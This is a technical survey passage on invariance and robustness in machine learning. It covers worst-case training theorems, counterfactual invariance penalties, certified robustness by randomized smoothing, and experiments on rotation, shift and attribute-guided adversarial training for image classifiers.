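The theorem assumes that the factor is independent of everything else worth keeping, but gender and profession are not independent in most real collections of biographies. It also describes a perfect solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach. The method still improves on the earlier results. When attackers could predict gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance, Simai and colleagues could still predict profession from BERT's representations 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method. On representations from a newer Llama model, they could predict profession about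 81% of the time, but attackers could still predict gender 63% of the time.

The decoder can also take the cleaned representation and a different value of the factor, and produce the representation that the input would have had with that value. The result is exact under the theorem's conditions and one mild further assumption. Simai and colleagues thus need only a record of the factor to build a generator, which changes the model's internal representation of a text but not the text itself.

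## What can be proved about it

Researchers can prove what an ideal version of the training would find. They can also prove that a finished model's answer to a particular input stays the same throughout a stated range of changes. No theorem guarantees that real training will produce an invariant model, because real training uses a limited sample and an imperfect inner search.

### The best worst-case model is invariant

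Yang and colleagues proved two theorems about ideal training, with unlimited data and a search that always succeeds. They sort all images into *transformation sets*. Each set holds every version of a single scene that can occur in the data, such as one house number at every tilt from −15° to 15°. $G^x$ denotes the set that contains the image $x$. A predictor is invariant if it gives the same answer for every image in a set.

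The first theorem concerns the predictors $f$ that minimise the worst-case loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\Big[\sup_{x'\in G^X}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

If the class of functions open to training includes every invariant function, then all of these minimisers are invariant.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best predictor gave several answers within one set, the inner search could pick the one with the highest loss for the given label. Replacing them all with the best single answer would remove that choice and lower the loss, so the original predictor would not be the best.

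In the coloured-digits example, a digit's shape might give label 1 a probability of 0.75, while a model gives it 0.9 when the digit is red and 0.6 when it is green. If the label is 1, the search picks green, for a loss of $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. If the label is 0, it picks red, for a loss of $-\ln 0.1=2.30$. The average loss is 0.96, compared with 0.56 for a model that predicts 0.75 for both colours.

This argument works only if the best single answer is unique. It is unique for the logarithmic loss on probabilities, but not for a count of errors, because a model can be more confident in red than in green without making more errors.

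The theorem also covers consistency penalties. If a zero penalty implies invariance, a predictor that minimises the ordinary loss among those with zero penalty also minimises the worst-case loss, because the two losses are equal for any invariant predictor. This supports learning labels from the original images only and using the penalty to enforce invariance. In practice the penalty has a finite weight, which allows some disagreement between predictions, so the exact result no longer applies.

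The assumption about the class of functions can fail when the model is too simple. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are two versions of an object with label 0, the inputs 2 and 3 are two versions of an object with label 1, and the model must be a straight line. Only flat lines are invariant, and the best of them predicts 0.5 everywhere, with a worst-case squared error of 0.25. The sloping line $0.5x-0.25$ is off by 0.25 at every input, so its worst-case squared error is only 0.0625. The line with the lowest worst-case error is therefore not invariant. Large neural networks are flexible enough to come much closer to meeting the assumption.

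The sets must also be disjoint, but the sets produced by norm-bounded perturbations overlap. Take six shades of grey, the first three labelled "dark" and the last three "light", and let the search move each shade one step either way. The sets around neighbouring shades overlap, so a predictor that is constant on every set must give all six shades the same answer and is wrong on half of them. A predictor that switches between the third and fourth shades fails only on those two, so its worst-case error is one third.

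Rotations avoid the problem if every image belongs to exactly one scene. Yang and colleagues have to assume this for digital images, because a coarse pixel grid could make a tilted 1 and a tilted 7 identical. Their training code searches wider ranges that do overlap, but the theorem describes the ideal sets inside those ranges.

### When invariance costs no accuracy

The second theorem adds a condition on the label:

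$$Y \perp X \mid G^X$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Once we know which scene an image shows, the version must carry no further information about the label. Under this condition, the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. The label has the same distribution for every version in a set, so the same answer is best for all of them.

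The condition can hold even when the data contain a spurious correlation. Suppose most cows in a collection of pictures stand on grass. If the animal determines the label, the background gives no further information about the label once we know the animal. Invariance to background then doesn't reduce accuracy in the limit of unlimited data.

On the coloured digits the condition fails, because colour carries information about the label that the shape lacks. The first theorem still holds there, but invariance lowers accuracy on the training distribution from about 85% to 75%. The condition also fails if the range of rotation is so wide that one set contains both a 6 and a 9.

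Overlapping sets can cause a similar loss of accuracy even when every label is certain. With only three shades of grey, labelled dark, dark and light, ordinary training can classify all three correctly. The best worst-case predictor answers "dark" every time and gets the third shade wrong, because changing its answer between shades would expose two of the three to errors. Yang and colleagues use this difference to explain earlier proofs by other researchers that robustness to pixel changes can reduce accuracy.

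The theorem also implies that if the data contain every version in each set, and the loss meets a technical condition, then every minimiser of the *ordinary* loss is invariant too, so no adversary is needed. But if the data contain only perfectly upright photographs, ordinary training does not determine the model's answers for tilted ones.

Yang and colleagues compared this with results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that naturally vary in tilt. Worst-of-ten training with a KL penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10. The direction of both results fits the theory. However, the natural variation in the finite SVHN dataset still left the ordinary model far from invariant. Its accuracy fell to 18.9% under the grid search, compared with 92.7% for the penalised model.

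### Why the direction of causation matters

When we have only a record of the factor and no generator, we can't compare two versions of the same input. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the factor $Z$ does not influence. If that part is independent of $Z$, the predictions are too. The causal graph determines which independence to expect.

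Suppose first that the label causes the text. A film critic's rating $Y$ shapes the review, and so does the film's genre $Z$. Of 100 comedies, 80 have a good rating; of 100 horror films, 40 do. A predictor uses only words such as "superb" and "dull", and it recovers both good and bad ratings 90% of the time in each genre. It labels 74 comedies good (72 correctly and 2 wrongly) but only 42 horror films (36 correctly and 6 wrongly). Its predictions differ between genres because the ratings do, even though swapping the genre words in a review would not change any prediction.

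In this example, the text causes the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the factor to ignore is whether the review praises or complains. Half of each kind are detailed, and readers are more likely to find detailed reviews helpful. Book buyers also tend to write cheerful reviews and to click "helpful" readily. Readers vote 90% of detailed praise helpful, 50% of brief praise, 50% of detailed complaints and 10% of brief complaints. An invariant predictor predicts "helpful" whenever the review is detailed, which is 50% of the time for both praise and complaints.

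| Task | Factor | Predicted positive, all reviews | Predicted positive, among those whose label is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a film | Comedy | 74% | 90% |
| | Horror | 42% | 90% |
| Helpfulness | Praise | 50% | 64% |
| | Complaint | 50% | 83% |

In the film example, the predictions are independent of the factor once we fix the label ($f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$). In the helpfulness example, the predictions are independent of the factor overall ($f(X)\perp Z$), but not within a label. Cheerful book buyers seldom find a complaint helpful, so a complaint that readers did find helpful is usually detailed.

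Each pattern has its own penalty. Let MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, be a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. For a factor and a label with two values each, the penalties are

$$\text{marginal: } \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0),\,P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0,Y{=}y),\,P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1,Y{=}y)\big).$$

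The wrong penalty can be nonzero for a predictor that is already invariant. In the film example, the marginal penalty is zero only if the model labels the same share of comedies and horror films as good, which requires at least 40 errors in 200 reviews. A model that ignores genre can meet this condition only by ignoring the rating words too. Otherwise it has to detect the genre and apply a stricter standard to comedies, so the penalty encourages the dependence on genre that it was supposed to remove.

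The direction of causation does not always determine which penalty is right. In the helpfulness example, the association comes from a hidden common cause, the type of product. If it had instead arisen because a website deleted most unhelpful complaints, the conditional penalty would be right, provided that the parts of the text influenced by sentiment have no effect of their own on the votes. The same choice arises with rival networks. A rival that receives only the representation enforces the marginal condition, while one that also receives the correct label enforces the conditional one.

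Veitch and colleagues tested the prediction with a language model that estimated the scores of Amazon reviews, a task in which the label causes the text. They planted a factor by changing "the" to "thexxxxx" in some reviews, which let them produce exact counterfactuals. Switching this factor changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also lowered accuracy. In another task where the label causes the text, deciding whether a product was clothing, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

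The correct penalty also protects against a change in the association. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives this for predictors that satisfy the conditional independence:

$$P(f(X)=\hat y)=\sum_y P(f(X)=\hat y\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)$$

The invariant predictor's accuracy does not depend on the link between factor and label, so the film predictor stays 90% accurate even if horror films become better than comedies. Veitch and colleagues trained models on reviews in which helpfulness matched sentiment 30% of the time, then tested them on reviews in which it matched 80% of the time. The model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

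In Veitch and colleagues' graphs, the part of the text that the factor does not influence must be statistically independent of the factor, apart from the links already described. If a hidden cause makes comedy reviewers write shorter reviews, the penalty also removes useful information about length.

### Independence is weaker than invariance

A model can pass the right independence test and still fail counterfactual invariance, because opposite changes to individual answers can cancel out. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no collection of conditional independences implies invariance for individual cases, or even limits how often it fails. When the variables are discrete, the invariant models occupy zero volume among those that satisfy any such collection, so a model picked at random from that set would almost surely not be invariant.

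*DISCO* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee. It assumes a graph in which the label causes the input and shows that conditional independence removes two average effects, the indirect and the spurious counterfactual effects. This rules out some harmful dependence across a group, but individual predictions may still change.

Recent theory shows a similar gap in learned generators. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example in which outcomes are points in a plane, scattered in a round, bell-shaped cloud. In one model, changing the action leaves each point where it is, while in another it rotates every point about the centre. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so both models give exactly the same distribution of outcomes for every action. They disagree only about what would have happened to a particular point under a different action.

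No measure of how well a model fits such data can distinguish the two. A picture generator could therefore produce perfectly realistic red and green digits and still change the slant of a digit when recolouring it. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a two-variable model with the same problem and shows that even experiments that set the variables cannot reveal the missing parameter.

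*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves, for its class of causal models, that ordinary data plus two suitable auxiliary environments determine the counterfactuals, so all models that fit these data agree on every individual case. The result requires the right environments and equations of the assumed form, so realistic output alone still does not validate a generator.

### Penalising variation within a group

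Sometimes we have several pictures of the same thing but no list of what differs between them. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use such groups in place of a generator. A group might contain photographs of one person, all with the same label. Their penalty is the average variance of the predictions within a group:

$$\hat C_\theta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac1{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-\mu_{\theta,j}\big)^2$$

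$S_j$ is group $j$, $m$ is the number of groups, and $\mu_{\theta,j}$ is the average prediction in group $j$. A picture without a partner adds nothing to the penalty.

In one example, each input is a pair of numbers, and the nuisance factor moves it in the direction $(1,-0.75)$. A linear classifier scores an input as $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. Its score stays constant within a group only if $\theta_1=0.75\,\theta_2$, so the direction to ignore can be learned from the groups. With just eight grouped pairs, the penalised classifier was almost perfect on test data in which the nuisance factor had shifted. The ordinary classifier misclassified every shifted example of one class.

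Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved a general version for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. They let an adversary change the nuisance factors by any amount. The ordinary estimator then has infinite worst-case loss with probability 1, because with any weight on a nuisance direction, a large enough change produces a confident error. The penalised estimator's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable as the sample grows.

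The result requires the nuisance factors to act linearly on the input, vary in every direction in training, have distinguishable effects, and appear in enough grouped examples. For example, if the photographs of each person differ in brightness but never in background, the penalty does not protect against a new background.

When a model is linear, training on small differences in a nuisance factor can protect it against differences of any size. If a linear score does not change when the brightness changes by 1%, it does not change at 100% either. A neural network's output can stay constant over the small range and still change beyond it. In a related result for linear regression, the penalty weight $\lambda$ corresponds to how much extra nuisance variation the model should withstand.

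### Certificates from randomized smoothing

A *certificate* is a proof that a particular trained model gives the same answer to a particular input under every change in a stated set. It is stronger than a failed attack, which may have missed a change that alters the answer.

*Randomized smoothing* produces certificates for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then the smoothed answer cannot change while the total Euclidean size of a pixel change stays below

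$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. Moving the input slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the two clouds overlap so much that the leading answer cannot lose its majority.

The guarantee relies on probabilities estimated by sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and each certificate requires thousands of runs of that network.

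### GLEAN and learned causal factors

Smoothing does not remove a spurious correlation. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) report that a smoothed classifier got 21.0% of test images right on the coloured digits and 72.0% on grey digits. The average certified radius, which counts each wrong answer as zero, was 0.07 with colour and 0.37 without.

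GLEAN, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, first trains an encoder with the IRM penalty on data from several environments. The penalty is meant to make the representation keep only the causes of the label. GLEAN then adds noise to this representation and certifies the classifier that takes it as input.

GLEAN converts the certified radius in the representation into one in pixels by limiting how much the encoder can magnify a change. An encoder is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the representation by at most $Ld$. A certified radius of $R_z$ in the representation therefore guarantees a radius of at least $R_z/L$ in the input, and GLEAN builds its layers so that $L=1$. The published theorem defines the smoothed classifier with noise on the input, but the procedure adds noise to the representation. The scaling argument applies directly to noise on the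 representation.

Qiao and colleagues compared GLEAN with four smoothing methods on coloured digits, on CelebA face photographs in which they had linked smiling with hair colour, and on DomainNet, a collection of images from several domains. All the tests used environments that differed from those in training.

| Test data | Certified at radius 0, best earlier method | Certified at radius 0, GLEAN | Certified at radius 0.25, GLEAN | Average radius, best earlier method | Average radius, GLEAN |
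|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.2% | 64.3% | 53.2% | 0.052 | 0.247 |
| CelebA | 31.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 0.122 | 0.233 |
| DomainNet | 33.0% | 63.0% | 43.0% | 0.127 | 0.209 |

Most of the gain probably comes from IRM. None of the four earlier methods protects against spurious correlations, and removing the invariance penalty from GLEAN hurt its results on the digits far more than removing the Lipschitz limit. However, at a radius of 0.45 on DomainNet, GLEAN certified 23% of the images, while two earlier methods certified 27%. Those two methods' scores barely changed with the radius, as one would expect from models that give nearly every image the same answer.

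GLEAN's certificate covers small pixel changes, but repainting a digit is a large one. If fifty pixels at full brightness move from the red channel to the green, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{100}=10$, more than twenty times the largest radius in the comparison. Qiao and colleagues prove that two images from different domains receive the same answer and radius if the encoder gives them the same representation. That depends on IRM having found the right factors, which the certificate does not check. Zhou and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, one sufficient condition for finding them is that every spurious direction shows up in some difference between the environments.

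### Certificates for brightness, rotation and other named changes

Randomized smoothing can certify that a model is robust to a specific change, such as rotation, by adding noise to the factor itself, in this case the angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) did this for rotation and translation, and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to many other changes.

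Brightness is an easy case because adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3 once. An attacker's change therefore only shifts the noise, and the radius formula applies to brightness instead of pixel distance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, $p_A=0.95$ and $p_B=0.05$, the answer stays the same for any brightness change below 0.49, however many pixels it affects. Li and colleagues call changes *resolvable* if they combine into a single change of the same kind. Contrast, blur and whole-pixel translation with mirrored edges are also resolvable, although some need more complicated formulas.

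Rotation is harder because rotating a digital image requires estimating values between pixels, so turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once. Li and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

1. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify each copy within a radius $R$.
2. They calculate an upper bound $M$ on the pixel distance between any angle in the range and the nearest sampled one.
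3. If $M$ is smaller than $R$ for every copy, and the answers agree, the small certified regions cover the whole range of rotation.

The tests used 500 images from each dataset and allowed a 0.1% chance of error in the certification. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks adapted to each kind of change.

| Change | Range | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet under attack, smoothed model | ImageNet under attack, ordinary model |
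|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and contrast, the smoothed models were far more robust than the ordinary ones, and nearly all of that robustness was provable. For rotation on ImageNet, the smoothed model did about as well under attack as the ordinary one, and for scaling it did much worse. In those two cases the benefit of smoothing was the guarantee, since a stronger attack might lower the ordinary model's score.

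Certificates can also be computed without random sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, bound each pixel's value, as a function of the angle, between two straight lines. They fit the lines to a few sampled angles, calculate how far the true value could stray between the samples, and widen the gap to cover it. A verifier then propagates these bounds through the network to bound each class's score. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score, no angle in the range can cause an error.

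Super-DeepG, a tool from Cohen and colleagues, certified 98 of 100 handwritten digits for rotations of up to 30° either way, as many as the network classified correctly without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for its predecessor. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10°, while the network classified 74 correctly without rotation. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it certified 18 of 100 for rotations of up to only 5°, using a network without special training for rotation. The researchers, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify systems that detect runways during landing, but so far the method covers only classification.

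Other work has widened the range of changes covered. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies robustness to combinations of resolvable changes, meaning those where two changes of the same kind, applied in turn, equal a single change of that kind. *GSmooth* (2022) addresses complex changes that lack this property. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) moves towards changes of camera viewpoint, which a limit on pixel distance cannot describe directly.

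### What a certificate takes on trust

All these certificates apply to a formula for the change, which can differ from the real change. The brightness formula adds the same amount to every pixel, but a real camera cannot record anything brighter than full white, so darkening a photograph does not restore the detail lost in an overexposed sky. For rotation, Li and colleagues black out everything beyond a central circle, so their guarantee applies to pictures prepared that way. A real object turning in front of a camera may also reveal a side that the original photograph did not show.

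Each certificate also applies to only one input. Certifying 70% of a test set doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new photograph, which needs its own calculation. 70% is a good estimate of the share of new photographs that can be certified only if they resemble the test set. A certificate for brightness doesn't cover rotation, and separate certificates for the two don't cover a picture that is both darker and tilted. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images for rotations of up to 30°, but 61.4% when the brightness could also change by 20%.

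The proof also doesn't establish that the label should stay the same. Someone has to choose the range, and a model can be certified for keeping its answer even where the correct answer has changed. A learned generator adds another assumption. A proof that the answer stays the same across every background the generator can produce doesn't cover the backgrounds it can't produce, and it treats any accidental change to the animal as part of the background.

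## Controlled tests in which the experimenter sets the factor

An experimenter who rotates a photograph by computer already knows the correct label and can compare the model's answers before and after the rotation. Any difference comes from the rotation or a by-product of it, such as blank corners. Such tests can therefore measure how much one factor harms a model's performance and how much training reduces that harm.

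### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They scored each model on unaltered images, on randomly rotated and shifted images, and on the worst of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift in their grid.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 775 |
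|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| | Worst of 10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| | Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| | Worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

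Random augmentation almost solved the problem on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it made the model reliable under random changes, but the worst setting still caused errors on about four images in ten. On ImageNet it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and barely improved robust accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised robust accuracy by 21 points without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Because the experimenters set rotation and shift separately, they could also measure how the two combine. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 24.7% of images correctly under the worst rotation and 66.2% under the worst shift. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the model would classify about 16% of images correctly in both tests. It classified only 2.8% correctly under the worst combination, so it fails on many combined changes to images that it classifies correctly under any rotation alone and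 any shift alone.

Rotating and shifting an image can push part of the object out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The accuracy of ordinary models still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content is not the main cause of the drop.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not make models robust to rotations and shifts. On MNIST it lowered robust accuracy to these changes from 26.0% to 1.2%, and on CIFAR-10 the model reached only 6.0%. Voting at test time worked better and takes little extra compute. The model classifies several randomly changed copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, voting raised robust accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. It suits only models that already classify randomly changed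 images well, since it cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

### What the search and the penalty each contribute

Yang and colleagues used the same changes and the same grid to test whether a consistency penalty helps further. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 9.5%, even though its training already included random shifts of up to 4 pixels. Random augmentation with rotations and shifts raised this to 58.3%, and adversarial training with the worst of ten draws raised it to 71.2%. Adding a KL penalty to the adversarial training raised it to 77.5%. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

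They also tried the penalty with random changes, which makes it possible to separate the two ingredients. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Random, no penalty | Worst of 10, no penalty | Random, KL penalty | Worst of 10, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.3% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| SVHN | 82.6% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 92.7% |

On both datasets, random changes with a penalty did slightly better than the adversarial search without one, and took much less computation. The search added 13 points on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, but only about 4 with it. When computation is limited, the penalty is therefore the better thing to add first. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by robust accuracy on the test images. This inflates the penalised models' results, but probably not by much, because a wide range of weights worked well.

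On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the best combination of search and penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.6%, from 5.1% with ordinary training. The model still misclassified nearly half the images under the worst setting.

The penalised model also gained ordinary accuracy on SVHN. More varied training images alone do not explain this gain, because random augmentation without a penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 94.0%. On CIFAR-10 the penalised model lost ordinary accuracy. But when Yang and colleagues dropped the penalty and weighted the original and the worst image equally, ordinary accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, with a robust accuracy of 68.1%. A model can therefore gain some robustness to rotation without losing ordinary accuracy, even when most photographs in the dataset are upright.

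### Networks built to respect rotation

An alternative is to build the symmetry into the network. In an *equivariant* network, rotating the input rotates the internal features in a predictable way, so the final layers can discard the angle. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, whose layers are equivariant to quarter-turns, shifts and mirror images. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9%, but equivariance to 90° rotations does not guarantee equivariance to other angles, such as 17°. With random rotations added to its training, it reached 71.6%. An ordinary network trained on random changes with a KL penalty reached 73.5%.

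The pattern was the same on SVHN for two networks that first try to straighten the image. Adding random rotations in training raised the spatial transformer network's score from 36.7% to 79.3% and the equivariant transformer network's from 13.2% to 84.2%. An ordinary network trained with penalised random augmentation scored 90.7%.

Yang and colleagues also trained one network to predict an image's rotation and shift, and another to classify the image once these were undone. This reached 84.3% on CIFAR-10, higher than any of their other methods, but only when they subtracted the predicted change from the real one and applied the remainder to the original image, which a deployed system does not have. When they rotated the already rotated image back instead, robust accuracy was at most 44.9%, probably because each rotation cuts off more of the image and leaves more blank space.

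Researchers still develop equivariant networks, partly because the benefits may extend beyond rotation. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotation- and scale-equivariant layers improve robustness to pixel attacks without adversarial training. The most direct challenge to Yang and colleagues' conclusion comes from *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), which compares the image model VMamba with an equivariant version on a hundred ImageNet classes. Training VMamba on random rotations through the full circle lowered its accuracy on upright images from 88.0% to 86.5%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four quarter-turns. The equivariant version was more accurate and varied less, staying between 88.4% and 88.6% whatever rotations its training included. However, the study measures average accuracy at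 quarter-turns, not accuracy at the worst angle in a continuous range, and uses augmentation without a consistency penalty, so it does not repeat the comparison in which the penalised networks performed best.

For continuous changes, augmentation remains a strong baseline. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes it as hard to outperform for rotation, scaling and shearing. The paper's straightening network beat most of its competitors, but it and its competitors were all trained on augmented images.

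Built-in symmetry also protects a network only against the changes its designer specified. Some networks are built to handle *cyclic* shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the frame instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool such networks 11% of the time. Their remedy for large pretrained models brought the rate below 5% but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

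### Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that requires the designer to list the attributes that may vary, such as size or position, and to supply a differentiable stand-in for the process that produced the images. The stand-in can be a formula, as for rotation, or a learned generator, as for an object's shape or material. The method needs no images from the test conditions.

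Let $\alpha$ be the attributes of a training image, $z$ the classifier's internal features for it, $y$ its label and $\hat y$ the classifier's prediction. The superscript "gen" marks the same quantities for a generated image, with $y^{\text{gen}}$ the classifier's prediction for it. The search for new attributes minimises

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}}(y,y^{\text{gen}})+\ell_{\text{BCE}}(\hat y,y^{\text{gen}})-\beta\big(\lambda_1\lVert z-z^{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert\alpha-\alpha^{\text{gen}}\rVert^2\big).$$

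The first two terms are classification losses that keep the prediction for the new image close to the true label and to the prediction for the original. The part in brackets rewards images whose features and attributes are far from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the size of that reward.

Gokhale and colleagues describe the method as a worst-case search whose inner step maximises the classification loss. However, the update they give lowers that loss while moving the image away from the original. It therefore searches for the image least like the original that the classifier still recognises, rather than the one it classifies worst. This is a sensible choice because a learned generator can easily change an image so much that its label no longer applies, and a low classification loss is some evidence that this has not happened.

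Training begins with only the original images. At set intervals, the program samples some of them, usually 30% of the training set, adjusts each image's attributes in 10 or 15 gradient steps, and adds the generated images to the training data. The three tests use different generators.

For the first test, Gokhale and colleagues made CLEVR-Singles, a set of computer-rendered pictures of a single object in one of eight colours. The task is to name the colour, and shape, size, material and position are nuisance factors. Shape had already misled a model in the parent dataset, *CLEVR* (2016), where cubes and cylinders came in different colours during training. When the two shapes swapped colours at test time, the model's accuracy on questions about their colour fell from 85% to 51%. CLEVR-Singles instead holds back some combinations of attributes for the test. The generator is AttGAN, an image-editing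 network designed for faces, which Gokhale and colleagues retrained on the training pictures.

The second test uses handwritten digits, and its generator is a formula that rotates, shifts and scales them. The third uses CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur and compression, all at the highest severity. Its generator only blurs the pictures and adds noise, as a rough substitute for all 15 corruptions.

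| Test | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Attribute-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Singles, new sizes and positions | 89.9% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| CLEVR-Singles, material and position | 59.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| Digits, moved, turned and scaled | 21.9% | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.4% | 70.5% | 72.3% |

These tests used random changes, held-out combinations or a fixed set of corruptions, and nobody searched for the setting on which each model fails. The figures are therefore not robust accuracies in the sense used for rotations above. The gap between random and worst-case scores in Engstrom and colleagues' tests shows how much lower accuracy can be under such a search.

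The design of each test also limits what we can conclude from the gains. In the "material and position" test, the training pictures show metal and rubber objects in both upper quarters of the scene, and the test pictures show both materials in the lower quarters, so only the position is new. AttGAN was trained on the same training pictures, so it had no examples of objects in the lower half either. This may be why accuracy reached only 69.5%, compared with almost 100% on familiar positions.

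For the digits, nearly all the improvement was on shifted images, where accuracy rose from 27.7% to 53.0%. Accuracy on rotated and scaled digits rose by half a point or less. The test shifted digits by up to 10 pixels, more than a third of the image's width, which can push part of a digit out of the frame. Generating more images, 70% instead of 30%, raised accuracy on the combined changes to about 50%. On the corrupted photographs, accuracy rose by 20 points for noise, 7 for weather and 5 for blur, and did not change for digital corruptions such as compression. The gain for weather is more informative than the gain for noise, because the generator could add noise but not fog.

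A more serious gap is that Gokhale and colleagues did not compare their search with random settings of the same generator. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, random augmentation alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from adversarial training. Gokhale and colleagues' closest comparison is with the competing method for digits, which trained on images from a learned model of the same changes and scored only two points lower. Their experiments are good evidence that naming the factors and generating new values of them helps, but provide little evidence about whether the search matters.

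The search can also produce pictures whose labels are wrong. Every training picture contained only one object. With a suitable $\beta$, AttGAN sometimes produced several objects of the same colour, so the colour label was still correct. With a higher $\beta$, it produced objects of *different* colours in one picture, which kept its original label even though no single colour was correct. The reward for distance had outweighed the two terms that protect the label. Those terms were a weak safeguard because they depend on the classifier that is still in training.

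### Searching many factors at once

Later work has confirmed that the choice of search matters and has searched over far more factors. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system that finds the corners of a runway in a photograph and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Rolling the camera moves the corners in the picture but not the aircraft, so the calculated position should stay the same. They counted an error of more than a kilometre as a failure.

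Theau and Ducoffe tested an existing system without trying to make it more robust. On 100 images, a gradient search over rotation did no better than random draws, and it did worse when contrast could also vary. This extends Engstrom and colleagues' finding from classification to a continuous measurement. A global search, which divides the range into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could contain the worst case, found more failures than either. With rotations of up to 30° and extreme contrast, it found a failure on nearly every image.

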